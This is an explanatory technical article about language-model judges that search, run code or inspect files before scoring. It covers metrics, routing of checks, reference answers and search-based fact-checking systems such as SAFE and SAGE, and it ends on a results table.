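# Language-model judges that search, run code or inspect files before scoring

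## What a judge with tools can check that a text-only judge cannot

A language-model judge is a language model that scores, ranks or accepts another model's output. Developers turned to these judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which mostly measure a text's overlap with a reference answer, work poorly on open-ended writing. The judge assesses a candidate, which may be a reply, a program or the run of an agent (a model that carries out a task by taking actions in software). A text-only judge decides from its own knowledge and the text or images it receives. A tool-using judge can also search the web, run code, open files or use similar tools before it decides.

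If a user asks for a reply of at least 321 words and a model returns one of about that length, a text-only judge has to estimate the count, but a judge with a Python interpreter can split the reply at spaces, count the pieces and compare the total with 321.

Estimates of this sort can be poor. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small models write 1,000 summaries of 100 to 400 tokens (the word fragments that models process), then gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked for its length. The error grew as the summaries got longer, whether the models estimated tokens, words or sentences. Larger models have limits too. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) showed 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. Among the models whose limit they could locate, the median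 model counted exactly up to 50 items, the best up to 627, and Claude Fable 5 up to 317. Letting the models reason first did not change the median.

The words of a reply are not identical, though, so a judge could number them one by one in its reasoning. Dai and Fan found that three models could track values they could write down at loads up to several times their counting limits. A strong text-only judge may therefore get the 321-word case right, but slowly and without any guarantee. One line of code can do the count once someone has decided what a word is. The checker in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits text at white space and includes headings. A reply with 318 words of body text and a six-word heading passes under that rule but fails if headings are excluded, and the judge can't determine by running code which rule the user had in mind.

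### What judges are for

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes several uses for judges. During training, judges supply preference signals that show which of a model's answers were better. When a model is in use, a judge can pick the best of several sampled answers, a method called best-of-N. Developers also use judges in place of human graders to compare models, and to filter synthetic training data. Wrong verdicts put models in the wrong position on a leaderboard and, during training, teach a model to do more of whatever the judge wrongly rewarded.

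Reward models do some of the same jobs without writing anything. A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual formula for turning two such numbers into the probability that answer $y_1$ is better than answer $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ is better}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \quad \text{where } d = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$$

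Only the difference $d$ between the rewards matters. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being better. Training adjusts the model until the answers people preferred score above the ones they rejected.

When a judge writes out an analysis before its verdict, a reader can inspect the analysis, and the judge can pause partway through to call a tool. Without a tool, the extra reasoning does not settle whether a reply meets an exact requirement. Each item in one part of the *RewardBench 2* test offers four replies, only one of which obeys an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u". Random choice would score 25%. The best reward model in the main results scored 66.3% on these items, compared with 96.7% on safety questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model used as a judge, scored 61.9% on the same instruction items.

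### Fixed verdicts and evidence-gathering verdicts

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write text-only judging as a single function:

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, $C$ is the context that comes with it (grading instructions, reference answers, worked examples), $J$ is the judge and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. Whatever the verdict rests on has to be in $x$, in $C$, or in what the judge already knows. For a judge that gathers evidence they write a loop instead. The judge starts from a state $s_0$, which holds the candidate and its context, and each step $t$ then has three parts:

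1. The judge chooses an action, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$. The state $s_t$ is everything the judge has to go on at that step, and the policy $\pi$ is its way of choosing what to do next, such as running a script or opening a page. The sign $\sim$ means that the choice can involve chance.
2. The action returns an observation, $o_t = \Omega(a_t)$, where $\Omega$ stands for whatever carries out the action.
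3. The judge updates its state, $s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$. The function $u$ adds the new observation to what the judge already had.

After $T$ steps the judge stops, and a function $g$ turns the final state into the verdict, $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$. In the word-count case, $s_0$ holds the request and the reply, $a_0$ is a line of Python, $o_0$ is the number 318, and $g$ returns "fails" after one step.

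A judge that uses tools can still reach a wrong verdict. If its script counts the wrong thing, the judge gets a precise but wrong number. You et al. warn that a verdict can look well supported even when the search returned weak evidence or the judge misread a tool's output.

The pair $(x, C)$ can lack two kinds of evidence. The first is a fact outside the judge's knowledge. For example, whether a medical answer recommends the right dose depends on current prescribing information, which may be in neither the prompt nor the judge's training data. A judge that cannot look it up relies on what it learned in training, and may mark down a correct answer because the information is new.

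A judge with tools can also check a state of the world that nobody wrote down. Suppose an agent edits a document, sees the new text on screen and reports success, but never saves the file. The trajectory, the record of the agent's observations and actions, looks like a completed task. The judge has to open the file on disk to find out that it still has the old text.

*OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automated graders on 120 computer tasks that people had also graded. A program that inspected the applications' final state matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, while a language-model judge that could request more screenshots from the recorded run matched it on 95. Access to the final state can't be credited with the whole difference, because the more accurate grader was also a hand-written program rather than a model, but more screenshots are of little use when the decisive fact never appeared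 on screen.

A text-only judge has the whole reply in its input $x$ but no dependable way to count its words. Other evidence does not exist until the judge acts. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge enters a simulated world as one of its characters, walks up to the agent under test and asks it to fetch a coffee. It then watches what the agent says and does over the following turns, and either sets up another encounter or gives its verdict.

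Judges also differ in how they choose their checks. In the example of the unsaved document, a judge with a fixed sequence always opens the file, compares the text and reports. A judge that plans first reads the task, finds that it also called for an email, and lists both checks before running either. A judge that revises its checks may find no file at the expected path, search the neighbouring folders, find a copy under another name, and reread the task to see whether the name mattered. Only this last judge is agentic in the strict sense, because it chooses each check based on what earlier checks returned.

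You et al. use the label "Agent-as-a-Judge" more broadly. They include systems that run fixed retrieval or testing before a verdict and debates in which one model reassesses another's reasons, but they exclude several copies of a judge that merely vote. This looser usage is common, so a system's name is weak evidence of how much freedom it has. More freedom is not always better, because a fixed sequence puts every candidate through the same checks, which makes scores easier to compare. However, a flaw in an early step of the sequence affects every later step.

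### Measuring a judge

A pointwise judge scores one candidate at a time, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two. The simplest measure for either is agreement, the share of verdicts that match reference labels, which usually come from human experts or problems with known answers. Agreement suits pairwise tests because each pair has one winner, so a judge that guesses will be right about half the time. Pointwise results are harder to interpret because one kind of candidate often far outnumbers the other.

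Suppose two judges grade the same 200 agent runs, of which experts have labelled 160 successful and 40 failed. All the counts are invented.

| | How to compute it | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | successful runs accepted | 152 | 136 |
| False negatives (FN) | successful runs rejected | 8 | 24 |
| False positives (FP) | failed runs accepted | 24 | 8 |
| True negatives (TN) | failed runs rejected | 16 | 32 |
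| Agreement, or accuracy | (TP + TN) / all runs | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 86.4% | 94.4% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and TN / (TN + FP) | 67.5% | 82.5% |

F1 combines precision, the share of accepted runs that succeeded, with recall, the share of successful runs that the judge accepted. Agreement doesn't distinguish these judges, and A's F1 is slightly higher, even though A accepts 60% of the failed runs and B only 20%. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because its formula leaves out true negatives. A judge that accepted every run would score 80% on agreement and 88.9% on F1, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

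Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend that measure for choosing a pointwise judge, and their argument is short. Suppose a model truly succeeds on a share $x$ of its tasks. A judge that accepts successful runs at rate TPR (its recall) and failed runs at rate FPR will report a success rate of

$$y = \mathrm{TPR} \cdot x + \mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1 - x)$$

When two models differ by $\Delta x$, the reported difference is therefore $(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}) \cdot \Delta x$. Judge A shrinks a true ten-point gap to 3.5 points and judge B to 6.5. Balanced accuracy ranks judges by $\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for agreement and 61.7% for F1. Balanced accuracy weighs both kinds of error equally, but a team that ships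 whatever the judge accepts may care far more about false positives.

In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked text-only judges whether replies met each requirement in an instruction. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.909 for identifying met requirements and 0.681 for identifying violated ones; human graders had 0.923 and 0.744. Part of that drop occurs because violations were rarer, at about a quarter of the labels. The small open model Qwen 2.5 7B had 0.801 and 0.151, a much wider gap than rarity alone would produce. Judges generally did better on numerical and format requirements than on style or social situation. The requirements a script can measure are therefore among those that text-only judges already handle best, and a script cannot check qualities such as whether a letter of condolence has the right tone.

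Exact checks also make mistakes. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) collected more than 1,300 runs by web agents, with expert labels, and found that the rule-based checks common in such tests rejected many runs that the experts considered valid. These false negatives make an agent look worse than it is. A judge may also abstain when the evidence is insufficient, so its agreement rate means little without the share of cases it decided.

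### From reward models to agentic judges

Reward models were the first judges to be given tools. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) introduced Themis, which decides whether to call a tool, reads any result and writes a rationale before giving a single score. On test questions designed around its tools, average accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.3%. Accuracy on translation questions rose from 33.7% to 90.9%, but accuracy on web-search questions fell from 72.4% to 64.9%. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) proposed using agents to evaluate other agents. On software-development tasks, its judge performed about as well as human evaluators, and better than a plain language-model judge on the more complex requirements.

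*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found the clearest benefit on advanced coding answers, some benefit on long factual ones and mixed results in mathematics, with added cost and complexity. Later that year Xu and colleagues trained a judge to run code, whereas most earlier systems had relied on prompting alone. In January 2026 You and colleagues sorted judges into those that follow set procedures, those that react to intermediate results, and a few that rewrite their own grading criteria as they work. By November their survey had catalogued the tools used by 34 judges, of which 17 could execute code and 13 could search the web. On benchmarks of fixed answer pairs, however, agentic judges did not consistently outperform models that only reason in text.

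## Deciding when a judge should use a tool

A tool improves a verdict only if the judge lacks some piece of evidence, the tool can return it, the system picks that tool, and the judge reads the result correctly. A simpler change may bring the same improvement, such as a better prompt or a reference answer, which is a known good answer given to the judge along with the answer being scored.

Suppose a judge compares two descriptions of the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one of which gives it eight storeys and the other nine. If the judge can't recall the correct number, a web search or a reference answer that includes it can settle the question. If the judge can recall the number but didn't compare the descriptions fact by fact, a prompt that tells it to do so may be enough. If the descriptions agree on every fact and one is simply better written, a search won't help. If the user had instead asked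 how to get past the tower's alarms, the better reply would probably be a refusal, even if the other reply were accurate.

### Ways of choosing a tool

The simplest method is a fixed rule. You et al. describe judges that use a signal, such as the type of answer, to send the case to a search engine, a code interpreter or a mathematical solver.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, gave the sorting to a language model, which they call a router. It reads the user's instruction and a short description of each available check, and decides which checks to run before any of them starts. One check compares the factual claims in two replies, and the other writes Python to test exact requirements such as length. A reply's total score is

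$$r(x, y) = \lambda \, r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x, y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i \, a_i(x, y)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model, $A_x$ is the set of checks the router chose for instruction $x$, and $a_i$ is the result of check $i$, between 0 and 1. Peng and colleagues set the weights $\lambda$ and $w_i$ to 1. A routing mistake therefore leaves out a relevant check or adds points for an irrelevant one.

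To measure the effect of these mistakes, the researchers bypassed the router and ran the appropriate check on each benchmark. With GPT-4o mini, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 76.7% on RM-Bench and from 68.2% to 70.1% on JudgeBench, two tests that include factual correctness. With the smaller Llama 3 8B, it rose from 66.4% to 79.5% on RM-Bench and from 52.9% to 73.1% on JudgeBench. The small model's routing had removed the entire benefit of the checks on JudgeBench, where the same system scored 55.5% when a single overall score from the model replaced each check, compared with 52.9% when the model chose the checks.

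A judge can instead start from the text alone and call a tool only when its evidence looks weak. This saves work on easy cases, but a judge that is confident and wrong will not search. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *SAGE*, found that judges without search tended to accept whatever the candidate said, even when the same model had answered correctly as a candidate. In one example, a candidate named the wrong singer for the theme song of the television show *Half & Half*, and the text-only judges accepted the answer.

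SAGE avoids this problem by searching in every case. In each round the judge writes a query, summarises up to three search results, and notes whether they support the answer, contradict it or are inconclusive. It bases the next query on those notes. Badshah and colleagues measured agreement with human graders by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With GPT-4o mini as both candidate and judge, kappa on a set of ambiguous questions was 0.38 without search, 0.65 with one plain search, 0.74 when the judge also summarised and assessed that search, and 0.91 after three rounds. A fourth round lowered agreement because the extra sources were often redundant or irrelevant. The judge runs a fixed number of rounds, regardless of what it finds.

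Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, also let the judge decide when to stop using tools. After each result, the judge either calls another tool, up to a set limit, or gives its verdict. They trained the judge with a bonus for suitable tool choices, which it received only when its final verdict was correct. The trained 7-billion-parameter judge scored 91.3% on the tests they built, compared with 62.8% for an untrained GPT-4o with tools and 54.1% for GPT-4o without them.

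Those tests overstate the tool-using judge's ability, though. In each pair, a model wrote the better answer with a source document and the worse answer without one, and the training pairs were built the same way. A text-only judge improved from 54.2% to 68.0% after training on the same data. On two outside benchmarks, the tool-using judge averaged 78.5%, barely above the 78.1% of a text-only judge of the same size.

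### Adding tools to an ordinary judge

Findeis, Weers and colleagues ran the most informative test of routing with a fallback in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They added three tools to existing pairwise judges and used the original judge alone when no tool seemed useful.

The procedure begins with a domain assessment, in which a language model fills in a short form about each of the two answers. For the search tool, the model records whether the answer contains facts that a web search could check, whether it reads like an encyclopedia page, whether it solves a maths problem, whether it reports a word count, and how likely a search is to help, on a scale from 0 to 5. The only item for the code tool is "Whether text might benefit from running code." Software then applies a rule to the completed forms to determine which tools qualify for each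 answer. If no tool qualifies for either answer, the original judge decides. If tools qualify for only one answer, the software chooses at random between the original judge and the tools.

Each selected tool then runs at most once per answer. The search tool splits the answer into separate claims and looks each one up, using steps from an earlier fact-checker called SAFE. The code tool sends the program to OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write and run its own tests over several steps but returns only its conclusion. The maths tool uses the same interpreter with different instructions, because the code tool did not work well on maths in early trials.

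For the final decision, a model receives the user's request, both answers and all the tool results. It writes a short justification and picks a winner. The tool results aren't binding, so the model can still prefer an answer whose code failed a test.

Findeis and colleagues restricted the judge's freedom because their earlier prototypes, which had less structure, were unreliable. They also tried giving GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search without the assessment form or the tool instructions. Agreement did not improve noticeably on any of four datasets, and with the longer of two prompts the model often failed to state its verdict in a form the software could read. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones may need less guidance.

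### The three new datasets

Some existing tests were too easy to show an improvement from tools. On one set of short programs, a simple GPT-4o judge agreed with the labels more than 97% of the time. Findeis and colleagues therefore built three harder sets of pairs.

| Dataset | Pairs | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 100 | written by GPT-4o mini, with any obvious errors corrected | written by GPT-4o mini, with one to three errors added by hand |
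| Competition code | 310 | the solution that came with the problem | a program by GPT-4 that failed |
| Hard arithmetic | 116 | the solution that came with the problem | a wrong answer by GPT-4o |

The Pisa descriptions come from the long factual answers. In that set, the researchers added wrong names, numbers and dates but tried not to change the style. Three people also judged every pair. They called 18% of the pairs ties and agreed with the labels 76.8% of the time on the rest, so the task is hard for non-experts.

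The judges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, models from 2023 and 2024. Some used a simple prompt to pick the better text. The judge from the ArenaHard benchmark used a more detailed prompt, which included instructions to write its own answer before comparing the two texts.

### What the tools changed

The table gives agreement with the labels. It includes RewardMATH, an existing set of 483 maths problems that Findeis and colleagues used as a further check.

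| Test | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, fuller prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition code | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition code | GPT-4o, fuller prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, fuller prompt | 87.9% | 92.6% |

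On long factual answers, the measured gain from tools depends mostly on the text-only judge used for comparison. Tools added 18 points over GPT-4o with the shorter prompt, but only 2 points, or two pairs in a hundred, over GPT-4o with the longer one. The longer prompt alone raised GPT-4o from 63% to 78%. The tool-using systems in the two comparisons were almost the same, because the researchers reused the same tool runs and changed only the fallback judge, which decided 2.2% of these cases.

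On hard arithmetic the tool-using judges scored about 56%, and the text-only judge with the fuller prompt beat all of them. With 116 pairs, the margin of error is about nine points, so 56% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The researchers also chose problems that GPT-4o had got wrong, and the wrong answer in each pair was GPT-4o's own. A GPT-4o judge that solves the problem again is likely to repeat its mistake and prefer the wrong answer. If it misreads the question, running code will only confirm the arithmetic of the misreading. The score is therefore weak evidence about maths problems in general, and the tools did help on RewardMATH, whose problems were not selected in this way.

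On competition code, the text-only judges chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. The correct programs all came with the problem set and the incorrect ones all came from GPT-4, so they also differed in authorship and style. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges, which are related to GPT-4, favoured its style.

Reversing the verdicts of the judge that scored 31% would have given a score of about 69%, close to the 71% that the same model reached with tools. A large part of the 40-point gain may therefore come from removing a bias that happens to lower accuracy on this dataset. The tool-using judge did pick the correct program well above chance, using a method that doesn't depend on style. A cleaner test would pair a working program with a failing one by the same author.

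The set of long factual answers is the best designed of the three, because the same model wrote both answers. But its errors, such as a wrong date or name, are the kind a search can find, so the test does not show how well the tool would handle misleading emphasis or an important omission.

### Losses where tools were not needed

A judge in regular use also receives cases that no tool was built for. Findeis and colleagues tried theirs on such cases, using chat and safety questions from RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs. Agreement fell by less than 2 points for every judge tested.

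Much of this is due to the fallback to the original judge, which decided 73.9% of these cases. Any loss came from the other 26.1%, where a tool ran, so an overall drop of 2 points would mean a drop of nearly 8 points on those cases.

On simple programming tasks, judges with tools did up to 9 points worse than text-only judges. The text-only judges were already almost perfect, so tools had few errors to correct and many chances to introduce new ones. Tools helped slightly on short factual answers. On RewardBench's own maths problems, they helped the judges with simple prompts but made almost no difference to the judge with the fuller prompt.

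The researchers then read 30 of the chat and safety cases in which a tool had run and the verdict was wrong. In 9 of them, the system had chosen the wrong tool. In a typical example, the better reply to a harmful request was a refusal, but the system fact-checked both replies and preferred the more accurate one. Better routing could prevent this kind of mistake, and Findeis and colleagues suggest adding a separate check for requests that a model should refuse. They also advise limiting each tool to cases where it is very likely to help.

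In 18 of the 30 cases the original judge was wrong too, so leaving the tools out would not have corrected the verdict. Six of those 18 also involved an unsuitable tool. In the other 12, the judge may have lacked something that none of the three tools could supply, or it may have reasoned badly. Badshah and colleagues found bad reasoning in 32 of the 100 cases they examined in which SAGE disagreed with human graders. In those 32, the search had returned accurate evidence and the judge had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

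### Better prompts instead of tools

The jump from 63% to 78% shows that a prompt can recover most of what a tool appears to add. Peng and colleagues found something similar in their factual check, which lists the points on which two replies differ, turns each into a question, gathers evidence and then scores the replies. The evidence can come from Google or from the model's own memory, and memory did slightly better overall, at 72.5% against 70.3%. When they replaced the check with a single request for a score, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.1% to 54.0%. On these benchmarks, the gain came from making the model compare the replies point by point, and search results added noise. A judge could not rely on memory for questions about last week's news.

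Other changes to a prompt have less predictable effects. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on plans listing the software functions an agent would call to carry out a request. Asking one judge for a separate score on each of four criteria, rather than a free-form assessment, improved its results by 4.8 to 6.5 points. The same change raised another judge's results by 3.9 points on easy tasks but lowered them by 0.8 on hard ones. Turning a judge's step-by-step reasoning on or off never changed the results by more than 0.3 points.

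### What a reference answer changes

A reference answer supplies the missing fact, if someone has written one and it is still correct. Badshah and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between reference answers and search. On the ambiguous questions, GPT-4o mini with three rounds of search agreed with human graders better (kappa 0.75 to 0.91) than GPT-4 with a reference answer did (0.70 to 0.76). On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the judge with reference answers agreed better (0.76 to 0.90, against 0.56 to 0.70 with search). The human graders had also seen the reference answers, which probably favoured the judge that used them.

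Reference quality affects a strong judge less than one might expect. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* tested this on deliberately misleading pairs of answers.

In that 2026 paper, GPT-4o judged 86.8% of the pairs correctly using a reference it had written itself, and 88.4% using a version that people had corrected.

A judge may also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with different ones and told judges to grade against those. Even strong judges often relied on their own knowledge instead. The replacements were artificial, but the same conflict arises whenever a fact has changed since the judge's training, which is when a reference is most useful.

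*AgentJudgeBench* has the most detailed evidence on references. Each of its 3,808 tasks comes with a correct sequence of function calls. A program compares the agent's plan with that sequence and scores the choice of functions, their arguments, their order and how much of the request they cover. Six judges then score the same four things as 0, 0.5 or 1, once with the correct sequence and once without it. Verma and colleagues define alignment as the average of $1 - |p - \ell|$, expressed as a percentage, where $p$ is the program's score and $\ell$ is the judge's. In a check of 120 tasks, human graders agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores, which makes it a reasonable but imperfect standard.

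Showing the judges the correct sequence improved the alignment of two open models, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. The losses were mostly in the scores for order. Verma and colleagues think these two judges followed the reference too closely and marked down other orders that would have worked.

Verma and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini the correct sequence for a different task. On plans of medium difficulty by Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini's alignment was 86.4% with either the right or the wrong reference, and 92.1% with none. They take this as confirmation. But a judge that copied the reference should have done much worse with the wrong one, so it seems more likely that having any reference made Gemini grade more harshly.

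References still helped on hard tasks if the judge could use them. The best judge with a reference scored 83.4% on these tasks, and the best without one scored 79.7%. Without a reference, all six judges scored between about 77% and 82% on hard tasks for most of the models that wrote the plans, so using a larger judge did not make up for the missing information. None of these judges had tools, so the experiment does not show whether running the planned calls would have worked better than supplying the answer.

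### A decision procedure

These results suggest an order in which to try things, from cheap to expensive:

1. Write down the fact that would settle the verdict. If the verdict turns on tone, or on whether the model should have refused, leave search and code out of it.
2. If the candidate and its context already contain the fact, improve the prompt. Have the judge write its own answer first, or compare the candidates point by point.
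3. If the fact is missing but stable, and someone can supply it, try a reference answer. Run the judge with and without it on the same labelled cases, and include a few wrong references to see whether the judge actually reads them.
4. If the fact changes over time, or exists only once a program runs or a file is open, choose a tool that returns that fact. Give the tool a narrow trigger and send every other case to the best text-only judge.
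5. Trigger the tool by the type of case if types are easy to tell apart. Rely on the judge's own doubts only after checking that it has them when it is wrong, and allow further checks only where they improve verdicts enough to justify the added time and cost.
6. Compare the result with the best text-only judge rather than the simplest one, on cases the tool was meant for and on cases it wasn't. Record which tool ran each time, so that routing mistakes can be told apart from mistakes in reasoning.

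## Checking factual claims by web search

A long answer can contain dozens of factual claims, some right and some wrong, so one web search about the whole answer can check few of them. Most judges of long answers split the text into single claims, check each one separately and combine the results into a score.

### One answer from start to finish

Suppose a user asks about a lighthouse and a model gives the answer below. The lighthouse and the search results in this example are made up.

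> Ada Renwick designed the Marrow Point lighthouse, which opened in 1871 and is 34 metres tall. It is one of the loveliest on the coast. It got an electric lamp in 1926, and the keeper's cottage floods when a spring tide meets an easterly gale.

1. The judge splits the answer into single claims. The first sentence contains three of them: the designer, the opening date and the height. The judge skips the sentence about loveliness, because no source could show that it is true or false.
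2. It rewrites each claim so that a reader could understand it alone. "It got an electric lamp in 1926" becomes "The Marrow Point lighthouse got an electric lamp in 1926." The claim about the cottage has to keep its condition, because "the keeper's cottage floods" is a different claim.
3. It writes a search query for each claim, such as "Marrow Point lighthouse electric lamp year".
4. It reads the results. These are usually the titles and short extracts that the search engine returns, and sometimes whole pages.
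5. It labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved.
6. It turns the labels into a score.

| Claim | What the search finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Renwick designed the Marrow Point lighthouse | A local history names her as the architect | supported |
| The Marrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871 | Two pages give the same year | supported |
| The Marrow Point lighthouse is 34 metres tall | The harbour authority gives the same height | supported |
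| The Marrow Point lighthouse got an electric lamp in 1926 | A museum page gives 1936 | contradicted |
| The keeper's cottage at the Marrow Point lighthouse floods when a spring tide meets an easterly gale | No result mentions flooding | unresolved |

For the last step, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use a measure called F1@K. It has the same form as the F1 score for judges, but here it grades the answer:

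$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

$S$ is the number of supported claims, $N$ is the total number of claims, and $K$ is the number of supported claims needed for full marks on coverage. If $S$ is zero, the score is zero. With $K = 4$, the lighthouse answer has a precision $P$ of 3/5 and a coverage $R$ of 3/4, which gives a score of 0.67. An answer that gave only the designer and the opening date would have perfect precision but a coverage of 2/4, and would also score 0.67.

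Scoring by precision alone would favour shorter answers, and models become less precise as they write more. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. About 94.5% of the facts were correct in 100-word biographies and 90.5% in 500-word ones. They attribute the drop mainly to the model running out of facts it can state reliably.

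The coverage term counts supported claims regardless of their importance, so an answer can earn full marks while leaving out what the user most wanted to know. It also depends heavily on $K$. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on one set of questions with $K = 64$ and 66.4 with $K = 178$. For each type of task, Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims across all the models' answers, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Under either rule, adding a model that makes many claims per answer can lower the other models' scores.

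Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, object that a single $K$ sets the same standard for answers to simple and complex questions. They replace it with a list of reference facts for each question and measure how many of them the answer includes. For questions from Reddit, the facts come from highly rated human replies. For the others, four language models answer the question, and the list consists of the facts in their answers that a search supports. These lists can't include anything that all four models left out.

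### SAFE and its successors

Checking claims one at a time predates the use of web search. FActScore (2023) split biographies into short facts and compared each one with a single Wikipedia page. Zhao and colleagues point out that this method rejects the statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* if it appears in a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, because the fact is on the film's page and not on Flaherty's.

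SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) replaced the Wikipedia page with Google Search. Google DeepMind published it in 2024, and most later systems are variations on it. SAFE splits the answer into facts, rewrites each one to stand alone and drops any that seem irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it writes a query and reads the results, five times by default, then decides whether the results support the fact.

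The developers compared SAFE with human annotators on about 16,000 facts. SAFE and the annotators agreed on 72% of them, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. The developers then examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. If all the labels they agreed on were correct, SAFE was right about 93% of the time and the annotators at most 79%. SAFE also cost about a twentieth as much as the annotators.

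The paper called this performance superhuman. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. SAFE could also search the web, while the human annotators, who checked facts from FActScore's biographies, could use only preset Wikipedia pages. Some of SAFE's advantage therefore probably came from better access to evidence rather than better judgement.

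Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which three annotators with full internet access labelled 786 facts from biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority label on 84.5% of them, FActScore on 70.0%, and the team's method, BAFE, on 89.3%. BAFE checks a Wikipedia page first and runs a single Google search only for facts the page doesn't support, which makes it about four times faster than SAFE and seven times cheaper. SAFE's repeated searches often returned duplicates, and the short extracts from Google sometimes lacked the context needed to interpret them correctly. BAFE's advantage may be smaller on subjects that Wikipedia covers less well than it covers people.

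VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, extracts only claims about events or states that a source could confirm, whereas SAFE tries to check everything, including opinions and personal stories. VeriScore also reads the neighbouring sentences when extracting claims, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Human raters chose its list of claims over SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. It found about 3 claims per 100 sentences in fictional stories and about 208 per 100 sentences in biographies.

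VeriScore searches for each claim word for word and reads up to ten results. The first result helped to settle the claim 35.6% of the time and the tenth only 13.3%, so reading further down the list brings less and less. *VeriFastScore* (2025) offers a faster version of the metric, and *Only Say What You Know* still used VeriScore in 2026, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. SAFE's steps also survive in pairwise judging, although they improved on a well-prompted judge by only two points in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*

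### Searching in rounds with TALE and SAGE

A short answer to a single question does not need splitting, but the first search may miss the decisive page. SAGE searches in rounds to handle this case. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad described an earlier version of the system in *TALE* (2025) and published SAGE at the ACL conference in July 2026. The two papers share many results, so they count as one body of evidence.

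In one example, the question is when someone last threw a perfect game in baseball, and the candidate names Félix Hernández in 2012.

1. The judge writes a query from the question alone, "last perfect game in MLB history". It leaves out the candidate's answer so that the search doesn't start by assuming it is right.
2. It summarises the top three results, which report that Domingo Germán threw one in June 2023.
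3. It reflects on the summary and notes that the candidate's answer looks out of date.
4. It writes a new query to close the remaining gap, "perfect game baseball MLB after 2012", and repeats the steps.
5. After three rounds it reads all the queries, summaries and reflections, and marks the answer as false.

You and colleagues list TALE among the judges that search only when their evidence looks weak, but its published procedure searches for every answer.

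Badshah and colleagues tested SAGE with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each as both candidate and judge, on 300 questions from each of five public datasets. The table shows how often two of the judges agreed with a GPT-4 grader that was given the reference answer, when scoring answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Dataset | Type of question | GPT-4o mini, no search | GPT-4o mini, SAGE | Gemini 1.5 Pro, no search | Gemini 1.5 Pro, SAGE |
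|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | recent or changing facts | 70% | 91% | 83% | 89% |
| HotpotQA | several facts combined | 64% | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| AmbigQA | ambiguous | 73% | 83% | 81% | 81% |
| NQ-Open | real Google queries | 70% | 72% | 70% | 74% |
| TriviaQA | trivia | 85% | 89% | 84% | 82% |

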